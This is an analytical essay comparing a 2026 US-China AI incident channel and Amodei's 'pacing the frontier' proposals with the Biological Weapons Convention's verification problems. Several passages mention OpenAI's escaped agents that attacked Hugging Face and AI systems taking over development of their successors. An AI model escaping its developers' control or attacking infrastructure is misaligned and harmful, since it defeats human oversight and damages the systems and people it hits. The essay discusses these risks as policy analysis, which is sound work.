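Four days before the accord, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in whether they call the subject "SI" or "AI". The governments promised to "exchange views" but accepted no limits on what either could build. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

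The incident channel resembles the consultations under the BWC's Article V. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, the first country's officials could quickly deny that the attack was deliberate, but the second country would have no independent way to check. A similar problem arose in 1997, when BWC members heard Cuba's and the United States' accounts of the alleged insect attack and could not decide between them.

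The channel's scope is also unclear. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. He also asks who would be at each end of the channel. The BWC has a comparable gap, because its members never settled where permitted research becomes forbidden development.

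Still, the channel could reduce the danger of mistaken accusations. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, calls it a possible "step in the right direction" for cases like OpenAI's escaped agents. OpenAI took days to trace the July attack on Hugging Face to its own systems. If an attack on Chinese infrastructure took as long to trace, Beijing might assume in the meantime that Washington was responsible. An early warning from the American side would be valuable even if China could not fully verify it.

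Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included this in a written statement.

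An unwritten promise is weaker than anything in the Biological Weapons Convention. It also leaves open which decisions it covers and how much a person must do in making them. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it. Inspectors would struggle to tell involvement from control, just as they struggle to establish what a biological laboratory is for. When Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House at least published the commitment.

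Neither government seems ready to go much further. At the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

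James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank, considers an international AI agreement premature. He would rather add to existing treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, because AI is not itself a weapon and nobody understands it well enough to set lasting limits on its performance. He also warns that China might enter negotiations mainly to slow American progress. He says that in earlier arms talks China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

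Amending the BWC would do little about the problems that most worry supporters of an AI agreement. The convention already forbids members to make biological weapons, whether or not they use AI. No inspectors would check compliance with a new clause about AI unless members also solved the dispute that has divided them since 2001. The clause also wouldn't cover accidents in which developers lose control of a system. Lewis has a better case for keeping the first negotiations small, since every additional government makes agreement harder. The United States and China could negotiate a limit between themselves without giving Russia or Iran a chance to block it.

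### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal from the head of an AI company. Amodei wants to slow the improvement of AI models, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable.

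His plan has three parts:

- Embedded evaluators. Each leading company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the same kind of continuing access as its employees. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, examine how it trained its models, and report incidents.
- Coordination within democracies. Companies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says that some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
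- Global coordination. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

Embedded evaluators would address the BWC's best-known weakness, its lack of verification. The 2001 draft protocol offered only short visits announced in advance, whereas an evaluator working inside a company could notice a change in its training practices as it happened. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Those supervisors have state authority, however, while evaluators who work at a company's invitation can report a problem but can't order the company to stop.

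Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them too. According to thezvi's blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. If so, the arrangement already has the same problem as the biological protocol, because restrictions meant to protect intellectual property could also hide a violation.

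In November Amodei went further and proposed principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. A law could correct two weaknesses of the White House Accord by giving evaluators the right of access and penalizing companies that deceived them. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has filed draft papers for a possible share offering, so the public has good reason to want more than the company's own assurances.

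The global part of the plan is much less developed. Amodei himself considers an international agreement on pace "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He also wants democracies to keep their lead over authoritarian countries "as large as possible". To that end, he supports measures including restrictions on China's access to chips and stronger protection against distillation and model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

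Those measures would make it harder for China to overtake American companies that slowed down. They could also make China less willing to join an agreement, because the agreed limit would preserve its rival's lead. Soviet leaders objected to the Baruch Plan for a similar reason. In the model, a country that expects to remain behind has more to gain from cheating, though it has fewer chips to cheat with. Developing countries' complaints about export controls have delayed work on the BWC for decades, and Amodei's plan could produce the same dispute with a far more powerful country.

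American companies could still learn from embedded evaluators how to admit outsiders without losing secrets, much as the chemical industry learned from practice inspections before the chemical weapons treaty. But China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies. An international version would need inspectors who answered to both governments or to an organisation that both accepted, and Chinese developers would have to admit them too.
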